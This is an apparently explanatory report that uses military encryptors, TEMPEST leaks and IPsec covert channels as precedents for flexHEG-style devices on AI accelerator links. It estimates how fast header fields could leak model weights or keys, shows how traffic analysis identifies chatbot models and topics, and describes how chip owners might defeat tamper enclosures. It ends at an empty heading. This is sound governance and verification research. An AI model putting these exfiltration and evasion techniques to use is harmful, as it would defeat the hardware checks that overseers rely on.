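# Inline encryptors, firewalls and data diodes as precedents for controls placed on AI chip links

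## What is an inline security device, and why propose one for AI chips?

An inline security device is a separate piece of equipment placed on a communication link so that all traffic must pass through it. Some encrypt the traffic, some block part of it, and some let it flow in only one direction. Armies put them on lines that carry classified messages, and companies put them between the office network and the internet. In recent years, researchers in AI governance have proposed a similar device for accelerators, the chips (such as GPUs and Google's TPUs) that companies use to train and run large AI models. It would sit on the links between an accelerator and the rest of the world, where it could record, encrypt or block traffic and so help show that the chip's owner is following an agreed rule.

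Engineers often call an inline device a "bump in the wire", a phrase that also appears in internet standards. *Security Architecture for the Internet Protocol* (Kent and Seo, 2005) describes IPsec, a standard way to encrypt and authenticate internet packets, and lists three places to implement it. Engineers can build it into the operating system's networking code, which requires access to the source. Where they can't change that code, as on many old systems, they can insert IPsec between it and the network card's driver, an arrangement called "bump-in-the-stack". Or they can put IPsec on a dedicated processor on the line itself. This is the bump in the wire, which Kent and Seo call "a common design feature of systems used by the military" and of some commercial ones.

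Security software is only as trustworthy as the computer it runs on, because anyone who takes over the operating system can switch it off. A separate box on the link keeps working when the machine behind it is compromised, and one box can serve a whole network. But the box handles only what crosses the link and can't monitor what happens inside the machine. It also tends to have its own network address, as Kent and Seo note, which attackers can target.

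A tap does less than an inline device because it only copies the traffic on a link for someone to examine. A passive tap, such as a splitter that diverts part of the light in an optical fibre, cannot alter or stop the traffic; an active tap receives the signal and resends it. An inspector can use a tap to learn that forbidden data crossed the link, but needs an inline device to block the data. However, a broken inline device can take the link down, whereas a broken passive tap usually only interrupts the record.

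Designers can also build the security function into the chip at the end of the link. A built-in function is harder to tamper with, since the signals never leave the silicon, but it needs the chip maker's help and a new chip. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, estimate that accelerators with a built-in mechanism would take 3.7 to 7.9 years from when the manufacturer starts work to displace ordinary ones in frontier AI development. A component added to existing accelerators could arrive sooner but may be easier for an attacker to detach.

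### Encryptors, firewalls and data diodes

An inline encryptor has two sides. Plaintext enters on what the military calls the red side, and ciphertext leaves on the black side, toward a line that outsiders may be listening to. A second encryptor at the far end reverses the process. Nothing sensitive must cross to the black side unencrypted. To enforce this rule, Kent and Seo have the device check each packet against a table of policies, then protect it, discard it, or let it cross unencrypted. The last option is a plaintext bypass, a deliberate path around the encryption, and real networks seldom manage without one.

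A firewall normally blocks some packets and passes the rest unchanged. Its rules typically cover source, destination and protocol, and more elaborate firewalls also inspect the contents when they are readable. The functions of firewalls and encryptors can overlap. Kent and Seo put a minimal firewall into IPsec itself, and they argue that the combination controls access better than a firewall and a separate encryptor would, because the cryptography authenticates the origin of each packet, while a firewall alone generally has to trust the sender's address.

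A data diode lets data travel in only one direction. It usually has a light source on one side and a light sensor on the other, with no hardware for sending a signal back. A power station can use one to send readings to an office network while preventing anything on that network from reaching the controls. An intelligence agency can use one to bring public material into a secret network without letting secrets out. The diode's main attraction is that this restriction depends more on physics than on software. But a diode does not check content, so a harmful file can still pass through in the permitted direction.

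### The links of an accelerator

An accelerator has several links to the outside, and they differ greatly in speed. The fastest runs to its memory, stacks of chips in the same package that hold the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and intermediate results. The links to neighbouring accelerators are the next fastest, and let a group of chips work almost as one; NVIDIA, the largest maker, calls its version NVLink. A host link, usually the industry-standard PCIe, connects the accelerator to the ordinary processor that feeds it instructions and data. Last, a network card connects it to the cluster network, which links thousands of other accelerators in the same data centre.

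Petrie and Aarne illustrate the spread with the H100, an NVIDIA chip from 2022. NVIDIA's Rubin chips have since overtaken it, and the company says its Rubin rack, which holds 72 of them, is "now in full production".

| Link | H100, from Petrie and Aarne | Rubin, from NVIDIA |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | about 3 TB/s | 19.2 TB/s |
| Chip to chip (NVLink) | 900 GB/s | 3 TB/s |
| Host | 128 GB/s (PCIe) | up to 256 GB/s (PCIe), or 1.8 TB/s per pair of GPUs on the direct link to NVIDIA's own processor |
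| Cluster network | reached through PCIe | 0.45 TB/s, both directions together |

One terabyte per second (TB/s) is 1,000 gigabytes per second (GB/s). A fast home internet connection carries one gigabit, or an eighth of a gigabyte, per second, so a single Rubin chip exchanges as much data with its neighbours as 24,000 such connections could carry.

Some sources still give older figures for Rubin. TechRadar's *Nvidia forced to dial back key bandwidth targets on Vera Rubin hardware* reports that in early September 2026 the company lowered the published memory speed from 22 to 19.2 TB/s and NVLink from 3.6 to 3 TB/s, without an announcement. According to Hardwareluxx's *NVIDIA reduziert Vorgaben für HBM4-Geschwindigkeit und NVLink-Interconnect*, Nvidia had trouble keeping the NVLink electrical signal clean at the intended frequency. Even at the lower speed, NVLink carries nearly nineteen times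 the 160 GB/s per chip that Hardwareluxx's table lists for 2016. An inline device designed for one generation of chips is therefore likely to be too slow for the next.

The table also shows that the device's load depends heavily on where it is placed. On the memory link, it would have to handle more than forty times the traffic of the cluster network. If it is placed at the edge of a single accelerator package, memory traffic stays inside the package and NVLink becomes the heavy load. If it is placed at the edge of a whole rack, NVLink traffic also stays inside, and the device handles mainly cluster network traffic.

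### The flexHEG proposal

The most developed design for such a device is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, described in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), a study for the British research funder ARIA. Each accelerator and its memory would sit in a secure enclosure, a casing that reveals or reacts to tampering. A small, openly documented guarantee processor, also inside the enclosure, would check the accelerator's activity against a set of rules. In the stronger version of the design, a component called the interlock places this processor on the accelerator's data path, so all incoming data and instructions must pass through it. The guarantee processor could encrypt outgoing data, sign statements such as "this model was trained with less than a given amount of computation" without revealing the exact amount, and, if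 configured to, block forbidden workloads. An attempt to open the enclosure would erase the secret keys and could also destroy the chip.

Petrie and colleagues argue that rival states will not restrict their own AI development unless they can check that the others are doing the same. They also argue that inspections thorough enough to verify this would expose commercial and military secrets, and that no inspector exists whom every major power would trust. A device whose design everyone can audit might do the checking instead. Accelerators are a convenient place to attach it because frontier AI needs many of them and only a few firms can make them.

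Petrie and Aarne give two reasons for putting the control on the links rather than inside the chip. A single accelerator in a large training run appears to be doing ordinary matrix multiplication, and the nature of the whole computation only becomes visible in the traffic among many chips. An interlock can also treat the accelerator as a black box, so its designers don't have to understand or trust the manufacturer's proprietary circuits. The argument is plausible, but this placement puts high performance requirements on the part that is hardest to make fast.

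Other proposals for controlling AI hardware rely less on devices. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements or their verification. Seven include on-site inspectors. Four include verification mechanisms on the chip, and the same four include mechanisms off the chip, such as measurements of power and network traffic. The paper argues that an inspectorate with all declared chips in monitored buildings can always fall back on cutting the power, and that technical methods are useful because they let permitted work continue. It also finds that undeclared facilities are the weakest point of any such agreement. Inline devices don't address this weakness, because installers can't attach them to accelerators they haven't found.

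The published record also suggests that the device is not close to deployment. *Technical Options* set 2027 as the target for large-scale use. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a review from April 2026, cites an assessment that on-chip mechanisms have "low technological readiness" and lack functional prototypes. Petrie and Aarne mention a flexHEG prototype, but it measures power consumption from outside and is not on the data path.

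### Whom the device serves

Most of the equipment described so far protects the person who bought it. The firewall in a home broadband router is a protecting device that keeps strangers out, so the household has good reason to leave it on. Kent and Seo likewise assume that the user or system administrator sets the rules for IPsec. A constraining device enforces a rule against its owner. Some courts order convicted drunk drivers to fit their cars with a breath tester that blocks the starter when the driver has been drinking. The driver pays for the device, has access to it at home, and may badly want to defeat it. Film studios applied the same approach to the cable between a disc player and a television, using an encryption scheme called HDCP.

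The same flexHEG hardware can protect a chip's owner, by encrypting a model's weights so that a thief cannot read them, or constrain the owner, by stopping a training run above an agreed size. Petrie and colleagues leave open who would write the rules, with options ranging from the chip's owner alone to a quorum of states. In an intermediate case, a company accepts the device willingly because it wants others to believe a promise. The device must still withstand that company's attempts to bypass it if the promise later becomes a burden.

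Because of this difference, even a good record for the older devices is weak evidence about a device whose holder wants it to fail. An army that buys an encryptor guards it, replaces it when it breaks and installs its maker's fixes.

### Five tests for a precedent

The precedents therefore need examining for speed, leakage, assurance, behaviour on failure, and resistance to the owner. Most of these criteria have a counterpart among the 25 design goals that Petrie and Aarne list for flexHEG.

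Speed means whether the device runs at line rate, handling every packet without slowing the link. The design goals include no significant loss of interconnect throughput and no significant added delay. The two authors roughly guess that a total burden on developers equal to a 1 to 2 percent cost increase would be tolerable in ordinary circumstances, 5 percent if regulation requires it, and 20 percent with high-level backing.

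Leakage is whatever gets across despite the rule. Encryption hides the content of a message but not necessarily its length or timing, and Kent and Seo claim only "limited" protection for such features of the traffic. A sender can use them as a covert channel, smuggling information out through features that were not meant to carry it. On an accelerator, the owner might smuggle data past the device, or the device might pass the owner's secrets to a regulator or a foreign state.

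Assurance is the evidence that a device does what its maker claims and has no hidden functions. A written standard cannot supply it. Kent and Seo note that the security of their own protocols depends on the quality of each implementation, which the standard does not cover, and that poor random numbers or careless management can make a sound design insecure. The evidence for a protective device mostly has to satisfy its buyers, but the evidence for a flexHEG used under a treaty would have to satisfy governments that distrust one another. The flexHEG's designers therefore want open designs and third parties able to check the finished hardware.

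Designers choose whether an inline security device fails open, letting traffic continue unchecked when it breaks, or fails closed, stopping traffic. An office may prefer to fail open so that it stays online, but if a device that enforces a rule fails open, people have a reason to break it. Failing closed can disrupt AI training, because a training run spreads one computation over many accelerators and losing a few can hold up the others. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes the guarantee processor as a single point of failure for this kind of design, though easier to harden than mechanisms scattered across a chip.

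Protective devices are least useful as precedents for resisting the owner. Petrie and Aarne distinguish an owner who will cheat only if nobody notices from one who will cheat openly. A tamper-evident casing may be enough against the first if inspectors check it, but against the second the device has to disable the accelerator before the attacker gets through. From the public literature, they judge that the best enclosures are very difficult to defeat but that a state could probably do it. They could not estimate what each additional device would cost such an attacker.

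## How does a military encryptor keep plaintext away from the outside line?

An encryptor protects a message only if the plaintext has no way out except through the cipher. Plaintext signals can also leak through a shared power supply, a badly placed cable or the air. Engineers therefore practice red/black separation, keeping red circuits, which carry plaintext, apart from black circuits, which carry ciphertext, and connecting the two only through the cryptographic unit. *RED/BLACK Installation Guidance* (1995), a manual from NSTISSC, the committee that then set American policy for classified communications, requires that every conductor leaving a red device lead to another red device, or that its signal be encrypted before it reaches a black one.

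### Separate parts inside the device

*Design and Verification of Secure Systems* (Rushby, 1981) describes an encryptor that sits between a computer and a network and has four parts. A red component exchanges data with the computer, a black component exchanges data with the network, and a cryptographic unit connects them. The two sides also have to share some packet headers, so a plaintext bypass runs between them, and a small program called a censor checks what crosses it. Each part has its own box, and no other wires connect the boxes.

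The black component never receives the user's plaintext, so an attacker who takes it over from the network gets only ciphertext and headers. Rushby considers the software in the red component too large and complex to verify. His design doesn't need that software to be correct, because even a faulty red program can reach the network only through the cipher or the censor. Only the censor software and the cryptographic hardware have to be trustworthy. Rushby says the parts can share one processor if a small "separation kernel" isolates them as completely as separate boxes would.

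### Unintended emissions

Separate circuits can still leak, because a wire carrying a changing current radiates, and nearby conductors pick up the signal. *TEMPEST*, a declassified history from the US National Security Agency (which approves American military encryptors), traces the discovery of this leak to the Second World War. Bell Telephone had sold the military a machine that mixed teletype text with a key. A Bell researcher testing one noticed that an oscilloscope in a distant part of the laboratory spiked each time the machine stepped, and found he could read the plaintext from the spikes.

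The Army's Signal Corps doubted that this mattered outside a laboratory, so Bell's engineers set up in a building in New York about 80 feet from an Army cipher centre and recorded signals for an hour. Three or four hours later they had recovered about 75 percent of the plaintext.

Bell suggested shielding the machine, filtering its power and signal lines, and masking its emissions with other signals. The Signal Corps rejected the modified version because it had to be almost completely encased, which trapped heat and made maintenance difficult. Instead, it told commanders to control a zone about 100 feet across. In 1951 the CIA rediscovered the problem when it read plaintext from the same model a quarter of a mile down its signal line. Government engineers then tested other cipher machines and found that all of them radiated. On machines with rotors, the voltage on the power line also varied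 with the number of rotors moving. TEMPEST was the cover name for the whole problem.

NSTISSC recommends measures against each route that such a signal can take:

| Measure | Leak it answers |
|---|---|
| 50 cm between a red processor and black equipment, or 1 m if the processor radiates more | Radio emissions that the black equipment picks up and carries away |
| 5 cm between red and black cables, or 15 cm on long parallel runs, in separate ducts | Signals that one cable induces in another |
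| Separate power for red equipment, or filters on its supply | Traces of plaintext on the power line |
| Cable shields with short, solid connections to ground | Radiation from the cable; a long, thin ground wire can act as an antenna |
| Red and black sockets with incompatible connectors | A technician plugging a red line into a black one by mistake |
| Optical links where a signal has to cross a shielded boundary | Electrical signals travelling alongside the intended one |
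| A non-conducting section in pipes and air ducts | Signals that travel out of the building along the metal |

A certified specialist chooses which of these measures a site needs, based partly on how much of the surrounding space the site can inspect. With more than 100 metres of inspectable space, for example, the guidance does not require a minimum distance between a red processor and other black equipment.

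*MIL-HDBK-232A*, a US military handbook on such installations, treats red/black separation and TEMPEST as distinct because a building with correct separation can still have emission problems. NSTISSC notes that a system can leak even when all its equipment meets the standard, because cable lengths and grounding also affect emissions.

Plaintext can even leak out on the encrypted line itself. *Soft Tempest*, a paper on NATO's systems, uses the name Hijack for intercepting sensitive information that has contaminated a power line or a ciphertext feed. Peter Wright, a former scientist at the British security service MI5, wrote in his memoir that in 1960, after British intelligence had failed to break a French diplomatic cipher, he and a colleague noticed a faint second signal in the encrypted traffic. They built equipment to recover the signal, which turned out to be the plaintext.

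### From link encryptors to network encryptors

Older military encryptors protected one line at a time. The KG-84, which American forces used from the 1980s, encrypted data on a serial link between two points. The smaller KIV-7 did the same job in the 1990s and could communicate with it. This works when the data has only one place to go, but routers on a shared network need a readable address. The NSA developed the TACLANE, or KG-175, for such networks. According to *KG-175 (Taclane)*, a page on the cipher machine history website jproc.ca, the name is short for "Tactical FASTLANE", and about 20,000 units were in the field by March 2003, at nearly $10,000 each. The manufacturer, the American defence company General Dynamics, counted more than 52,000 in its *TACLANE Encryptor (KG-175)* (2008). The family now runs from small battlefield units to models for data centres, according to the company's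 *TACLANE Network Encryption*.

### One packet's journey

Current TACLANEs are High Assurance Internet Protocol Encryptors, or HAIPEs, which follow an NSA specification so that devices from different makers can work together. The protocols listed in the TACLANE's 2008 data sheet include the part of IPsec that encrypts packets. The NSA does not publish the full HAIPE specification, so the steps below follow the public IPsec standard, and a real HAIPE may differ in detail. Suppose an officer at one base sends a file to a server at another, across a network that a foreign agency may be monitoring.

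1. Each packet enters the encryptor through its red interface, which connects only to the classified network. The packet still carries the addresses of the officer's computer and the server.
2. The encryptor works out which distant encryptor protects that server, from a routing table or by automatic discovery. It then looks up the security association, a record of the key, algorithm and settings that it shares with the other device. (The KG-175 could hold 253 of these at once.) If none exists, the two devices negotiate one. If the rules forbid the connection, the encryptor discards the packet.
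3. The cryptographic unit encrypts the whole packet, including the original addresses, and adds a check value that will expose any alteration.
4. The encryptor attaches a new outer header with its own address and that of the distant encryptor. It also adds a number that identifies the security association, and a sequence number.
5. The packet leaves through the black interface. Routers can deliver it because they can read the outer header, but all they see is one encryptor sending to another.

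At the other base, the packet enters through the black interface. The receiving encryptor uses the identifying number to find the matching security association. It rejects the packet if the sequence number shows a replay or the check value is wrong, and otherwise decrypts it. It then checks that this security association covers the addresses inside, so that a site with permission to reach one server can't use its key to reach another. The original packet then leaves through the red interface, and the server's reply goes through the same steps in the opposite direction.

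### Keys, alarms and tampering

An operator usually loads the first keys from a handheld "fill device" that plugs into the encryptor. The KG-175 accepted preplaced keys, which both ends hold in advance, and fresh keys that two encryptors generate between themselves using a system called FIREFLY. Some later devices can also pass keys to one another over the network. Viasat's *KG-255X HAIPE and EDE-CIS Encryptor*, a rival product, lets an operator rekey a whole network from a secure location, so nobody has to carry new keys to the front.

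The encryptor also needs a cryptographic ignition key, a removable token without which its stored keys don't work. According to jproc.ca, removing the token makes a TACLANE unusable and unclassified. A guard can therefore lock up the token instead of the whole machine.

A broken cipher circuit could send plaintext while appearing to work normally, so encryptors test themselves. According to *TM 1-1520-240-10*, an Army helicopter manual, the KY-100 voice and data encryptor runs its tests and displays the results whenever the crew turns it on. Encryptors generally block their output during such tests and after a serious fault.

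If someone opens the case, a tamper circuit disables the device or erases its keys. General Dynamics supplied the KG-175 with a special ignition key for returning a unit to service in the field after a tamper alarm. Operators can also erase the keys deliberately, which the military calls zeroizing, and can do so remotely on some models. General Dynamics' *TACLANE FLEX (KG 175F)* offers a more thorough version called "Render Useless Zeroize", which the company also recommends for unmanned operations, where nobody can protect the device.

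### Controlled items and the lighter CHVP class

Many of these encryptors are controlled cryptographic items (CCI). The hardware itself is unclassified, and every unit has a label with the category's name, but holders must track it through a dedicated accounting system for cryptographic material. This tracking is a burden for a remote outpost or a joint operation with allies.

CNSS's *Cryptographic High Value Products* (2012) created a less restrictive class, the cryptographic high value product (CHVP). A CHVP contains only unclassified components and algorithms, and can protect information classified up to Secret. When it has no active key, its holder can treat it much like an expensive computer or military radio. If an unkeyed unit goes missing, the holder reports the loss to its own department's security authority and doesn't need to tell the NSA, unless there is evidence of theft or sabotage,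 which it must report to the NSA.

Most of the relaxed handling rules stop applying once someone loads a key. A keyed CHVP needs the same protection as the key inside it. If the device breaks and nobody can confirm that the key is gone, CNSS requires handlers to treat it as still keyed. The Department of Defense keeps an inventory of both classes.

CHVPs can also go to state governments, fire services and private companies that run critical infrastructure. A federal agency must sponsor these recipients, and it loads the keys for those that lack the authority to do so. General Dynamics' *Cryptographic High Value Product (CHVP) Encryption* recommends CHVPs for remote work, unattended equipment and missions with coalition partners. One of the company's CHVPs is a variant of an existing TACLANE without the CCI designation, which suggests that a device can do much the same job under lighter rules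 if its design contains no secrets.

### When one owner controls both sides

An army guards the red (plaintext) side of an encryptor and expects enemies on the black (encrypted) side. If a government required a similar device on an AI company's accelerators, the company would control both sides. It owns the chip, the building, the power supply and the network beyond the device, and it knows most of the plaintext because the data is its own.

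The single crossing still helps, and may matter even more, because a guarantee processor can only check the traffic that reaches it. Its designers have to find and close every other connector, including ports for testing and maintenance. They can worry less about training data escaping through faint leaks like those Bell found. Those spikes carried teletype text, whereas linking accelerators for a forbidden training run may require many gigabytes per second. But a faint leak could still reveal a cryptographic key, because keys are so small.

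Rushby's small trusted part also suits AI chip links. He assumes that the red software may misbehave, much as flexHEG treats the accelerator as a black box. However, his censor only reduces illicit communication to "an acceptable level", and an accelerator's owner could program the machines on both sides to exploit what remains. Encryption also does not restrain an owner who holds the keys at both ends. It would help if only the guarantee processors held the keys, because a chip could then exchange readable data only with chips that run under the same rules.

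Much of TEMPEST practice serves no purpose on AI chip links. Distance works for an army because the army controls the surrounding space, but the likely eavesdropper on an AI chip is its owner, who can put a probe against the casing and measure the power supply for as long as it likes. The secret at risk is the device's own keys, so the shielding, filtering and masking all have to fit inside the secure enclosure. The Signal Corps rejected a similar arrangement because of heat and maintenance. Heat is a harder problem now because a leading accelerator can draw more than a kilowatt, while the KG-175 used 40 watts.

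Separate interfaces remain useful because an inspector can see what each connector is for, and designers can keep the port for rule updates apart from the data ports. Incompatible connectors prevent accidents, but an owner who wants to connect the wrong cable can make an adapter. An encryptor mainly has to stop plaintext from going out, but a device on an AI chip link has to check traffic in both directions, because a forbidden workload starts with data and instructions coming in.

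The handling rules are written for holders who want to follow them. With AI chips, an outsider would have to check the inventory and the tamper seals. Someone other than the owner would also have to keep the key for recovering from a tamper alarm, because the owner could otherwise open the enclosure and then reset the device. The CHVP sponsor who loads keys for another organisation is a partial precedent for dividing control this way, though that organisation wants the encryption to work.

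The closest military parallel may be an encryptor captured by the enemy. The army can stop using the encryptor's keys, which leaves the captor with a device of little use. A regulator could cancel a chip's keys too, but the owner would still have a working AI chip unless the enclosure had also disabled the accelerator.

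## What must an encryptor let through unencrypted?

Routers deliver packets and manage the network using the outer header that an encryptor attaches to each packet. Some of the information they need comes from the red (unencrypted) side, so the encryptor needs a plaintext bypass to carry it across.

### What routers need to read

Under the IPsec rules of Kent and Seo, the outer header never includes optional fields that the sender added to the original. Three small fields can still cross from the inner header to the outer one:

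| Field | What routers use it for | The encryptor's choices on the way out |
|---|---|---|
| Priority mark (6 bits) | Sending urgent traffic, such as voice calls, ahead of the rest | Copy it, translate it, or always write the same value |
| Congestion field (2 bits) | Warning that a link is overloaded, so that senders slow down | Copy it |
| "Don't fragment" flag (1 bit) | Deciding whether to split a packet that is too large for the next link | Copy it, always set it, or always clear it |

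Packet-size limits also require a path in the opposite direction. Encryption lengthens each packet, and a router that can't forward the longer version may discard it and send an error message back to the encryptor. The encryptor can record the limit and report it to the computer on the red side the next time it sends a packet that is too long. But the router's message isn't authenticated, so anyone on the outside network could forge one. Kent and Seo let the administrator choose whether the encryptor acts on such messages or ignores them.

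Error messages can do harm even when they arrive through an encrypted tunnel. Kent and Seo give the example of three sites with a tunnel between each pair. If the encryptors don't look inside error messages, a computer at one site can send a second site a false report that everything at the third is unreachable.

Two encryptors also have to negotiate keys before they can encrypt anything for each other, so the policy table needs an entry that lets the negotiation messages through.

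### Rushby's censor

The censor in Rushby's design is meant to stop the red component from sending user data over the plaintext bypass instead of through the cipher. It makes "rigid procedural checks" that whatever crosses the bypass looks like a legitimate exchange of headers rather than raw plaintext.

A censor can reject a message of the wrong length, an address that isn't on an approved list, or a priority value that the site never uses, and it can refuse to pass more headers than there are packets. But it can't determine why a sender chose a permitted value. Malicious software on the red side could spell out a password by marking some packets urgent and others routine, and every header would be legitimate on its own. This is why Rushby promises only an "acceptable level" of illicit communication. He doesn't give a figure for that level, which depends on what the user has to protect.

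Rushby also discusses a system that checks meaning as well as form. The ACCAT Guard passed messages between a highly classified computer system and a less classified one. Messages to the more classified system went through freely, but a human "Security Watch Officer" read each message going the other way and decided whether to release it. This can work for written messages, but nobody can read hundreds of thousands of packet headers a second, and even a person with unlimited time would have trouble spotting a code in a sequence of priority marks.

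His verification method has a similar limit. To show that the red and black components have no hidden connection, an engineer takes a description of the system, "cuts" the permitted channels, and tries to prove that the components are then completely isolated. If the proof succeeds, the permitted channels were the only ones. The proof can rule out an unknown path around the censor, but it can't show what a sender might hide in the traffic that the censor allows.

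### Header fields as covert channels

Internet standards writers came to accept a small leak through the two-bit congestion field in packet headers, as Briscoe (2010) recounts in *Tunnelling of Explicit Congestion Notification*. Early designers feared that someone inside a secure site could signal to a person watching the public internet by changing the field. A 2001 standard therefore restricted what could cross and included a mode that blocked the field entirely. By 2005, Kent and Seo had accepted two bits per packet as a manageable risk, and their encryptors copied the whole field into the unencrypted outer header. Briscoe calls the result "perverse" because tunnels built for security left open a channel that ordinary tunnels blocked.

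Briscoe resolved the inconsistency by having all tunnels copy the field. He argues that encryption and congestion signalling have incompatible goals, so a compromise is needed, and that losing congestion signals could seriously harm everyone on the network. The covert channel through the field is also narrow, because an insider can send only two bits per packet outward and an outsider only one bit per packet inward. Genuine congestion marks add noise in both directions.

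The priority field is three times as large. Kent and Seo leave it to the administrator to decide, separately for each security association, whether the benefit of copying it outweighs the covert channel. For inbound traffic, the encryptor ignores the outer priority mark by default, because an attacker could alter it to disrupt other traffic at the receiving site. The sources disagree about the default for outbound traffic. Briscoe reports that encryptors don't copy the field unless someone configures them to, but under the header rules in Kent and Seo's table they do copy it, so an administrator who assumes the channel is closed could be wrong.

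A later standard, Hopps's *Aggregation and Fragmentation Mode for Encapsulating Security Payload (ESP)*, is stricter. It recommends against copying the priority field by default, never copies the "don't fragment" flag, and treats copying the congestion field as unnecessary. Its tunnels are meant to hide traffic patterns, and copying these fields would partly defeat that purpose.

A 1,500-byte packet occupies 1,538 bytes on an Ethernet link, counting framing and the gap between packets, so a full 10 Gb/s link carries about 813,000 such packets a second. If an insider can freely choose six bits in each packet, the channel carries about 4.9 million bits per second (Mb/s).

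| Fields that the encryptor copies | Capacity | Data in one day |
|---|---|---|
| Priority and congestion | 6.5 Mb/s | 70 GB |
| Priority only | 4.9 Mb/s | 53 GB |
| Congestion only | 1.6 Mb/s | 18 GB |
| None (the encryptor writes fixed values) | 0 | 0 |

These upper limits assume that the link is full, that the site's network lets software choose any value, and that the watcher reads the packets before another router rewrites the fields. But an insider can raise the capacity by sending smaller packets. Hopps calculates that a 10 Gb/s link can carry about 11 million encrypted packets a second if each contains only 40 bytes. At six bits per packet, that would be 66 Mb/s.

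Writing a fixed value in the priority field closes the priority channel completely, whatever the packet size, because the red side can no longer influence the field. This makes it a much stronger remedy than a censor that looks for suspicious patterns. Outside routers can no longer favour the site's urgent traffic, but the site can still sort packets by urgency before they reach the encryptor.

### What size and timing reveal

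Even with a fixed header, someone watching the line can see how long each packet is, when it leaves and how much traffic there is in total. A sudden rise in traffic between two headquarters may suggest an operation, even if every message is unreadable. Drawing such conclusions is called traffic analysis.

Many chatbots, for example, send an answer as the model produces it, in tokens, which are words or parts of words. According to *NetEcho* (2025), an eavesdropper who works out how packet length relates to token length can estimate the number of characters in each token. If several tokens share a packet, the eavesdropper learns only their combined length and has to estimate how many there are. *Beyond Data Privacy* (2025), a survey of privacy risks in language models, reports that attackers can combine such lengths with the predictable structure of language to reconstruct text.

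An eavesdropper can also prepare by querying the same public service and recording the encrypted replies. In *Whisper Leak* (2025), researchers set out to train a classifier to recognise a chosen topic, the legality of money laundering, from packet sizes and the intervals between packets. They had a language model write 100 versions of a question on the topic, sent each version to the chatbot under study 100 times, and sent 11,716 unrelated questions once each for comparison. They used 20 of the 100 versions only for testing, so that the classifier couldn't succeed by memorising particular wordings.

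*A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (2026) measures how well an eavesdropper can tell which model is answering. The models came from the Llama, Phi and Qwen families and had roughly 3 to 15 billion parameters. The researchers trained a standard machine-learning classifier on 168 features of the encrypted traffic, and kept each prompt out of either the training data or the test data. They then repeated the training with one group of features at a time:

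| Features available to the classifier | Score in identifying the model |
|---|---|
| All 168 | 95.7% |
| Bursts (groups of packets close together) | 94.2% |
| Packet sizes | 87.83% |
| Timing | 66.50% |

The pattern of bursts is nearly enough by itself to identify a model, and a defence that hides only packet sizes or only timing leaves most of the signal. The result may not hold for leading commercial systems, which are much larger and may group their tokens differently. The classifier was also tested only on models it had seen in training.

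Traffic analysis could also help an inspector learn something about what an AI company is running without seeing any contents. But the operators in such studies are not trying to mislead the eavesdropper. A company that wanted to disguise its workload could hold tokens back, group them differently or add meaningless traffic, so an inspector should treat traffic patterns as a reason to ask questions and not as proof.

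### Padding and constant-rate sending

The basic defence is padding, or adding meaningless bytes so that all packets have the same length. The sender can also transmit dummy packets when it has no data to send. IPsec has long supported both, but in the older method each outer packet can hold only one original packet, so a 40-byte packet, when padded, uses as much bandwidth as a 1,500-byte one.

Hopps's standard avoids most of this waste by combining small packets and splitting large ones to fill outer packets of a fixed size. The sender chooses that size and a bandwidth, and divides the bandwidth by the size to find how many outer packets to send each second. It normally adds padding only when it runs out of data. The receiver reassembles the original packets. An observer sees packets of the same size at regular intervals whether the line is busy or idle. strongSwan's *AGGFRAG Mode / IP-TFS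 (RFC 9347)* documents an open-source version.

Hopps compares the share of a 10 Gb/s Ethernet link that is left for the original traffic when the outer packets are 1,500 bytes long:

| Size of original packets | No encryption | Encryption without padding | Encryption with the older padding | Hopps's method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 bytes | 47.6% | 35.1% | 2.6% | 93.8% |
| 576 bytes | 93.8% | 88.6% | 37.5% | 93.8% |
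| 1,500 bytes | 97.5% | 95.3% | 48.8% | 93.8% |

The older method is inefficient even with 1,500-byte packets, because the encryption overhead makes them slightly too long for one outer packet and the sender must send two. Hopps's method adds little overhead when the line is full, and with small packets it even carries more data than an unencrypted link because it sends fewer Ethernet frames. On a 10 Gb/s link, it delays a packet by up to about 1.2 microseconds with 1,500-byte outer packets and 7.2 microseconds with 9,000-byte ones. Because it splits packets, losing one outer packet can damage more than one original.

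The larger overhead arises when the line is not full. A site that averages 1 Gb/s but sometimes needs 10 must either send 10 Gb/s all day, most of it padding, or let traffic queue at busy times. Accelerators in a training run often alternate between computing and exchanging results, so a constant-rate link fast enough for the exchanges would carry padding for much of the remaining time.

Hopps permits a fully fixed sending rate only where the user administers the whole path, because a sender that never slows down can crowd out others on a shared network. Elsewhere, the tunnel has to adjust its rate to congestion. An observer can see those adjustments, but they reveal nothing about the traffic inside as long as that traffic doesn't cause the congestion in a predictable way. In either mode, the observer can still see which two encryptors are communicating.

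### How much has to stay in

A rule such as "no model weights leave this building" differs from "no secrets leave this building" because weights are large. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about 1 TB if it uses one byte for each. A cryptographic key may be only 256 bits long. The same leak can therefore be harmless in one case and disastrous in the other:

| What must stay in | Time to leak at 4.9 Mb/s | Time to leak at 1,000 bits per second |
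|---|---|---|
| 256-bit key | 52 microseconds | a quarter of a second |
| 1 MB document | 1.6 seconds | 2.2 hours |
| Weights of 70 GB | 32 hours | 18 years |
| Weights of 1 TB | 19 days | 250 years |

For large weights, the designer doesn't have to find and close every covert channel. The channels only need to be so slow in total that stealing the weights would take longer than they stay valuable, and fixing the header fields and disguising the traffic pattern would help a lot with this. The guarantee processor's own keys are small enough to leak through even a slow channel, so the design has to keep them out of reach of any software that could influence the outgoing traffic.

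The total across all links matters because a data centre has many of them. An insider who could use the priority field on 100 links at once would move 1 TB in under five hours. Faster links also leak more, because the capacity of a header channel grows with the number of packets. On a single 400 Gb/s link with the same packet size, the priority field would carry about 195 Mb/s, enough for 1 TB in about eleven and a half hours. A limit in bits per packet, like the one that Kent and Seo accepted, therefore lets more data out with every new generation of network equipment. A rule about weights would need to limit bits per day for the whole site.

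How much a device must let through also depends on where it sits. A direct cable between two racks has no routers, so an encryptor there can hide the addresses and need not expose priority or congestion marks. A device at the edge of the data centre connects to a shared network, so it must let more through in plaintext. It also has to let the model's answers out to customers, and software that had access to the weights could try to hide pieces of the weights in those answers. Fixing header fields doesn't help with that channel, because the answers are supposed to vary.

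## Can a data diode be bypassed?

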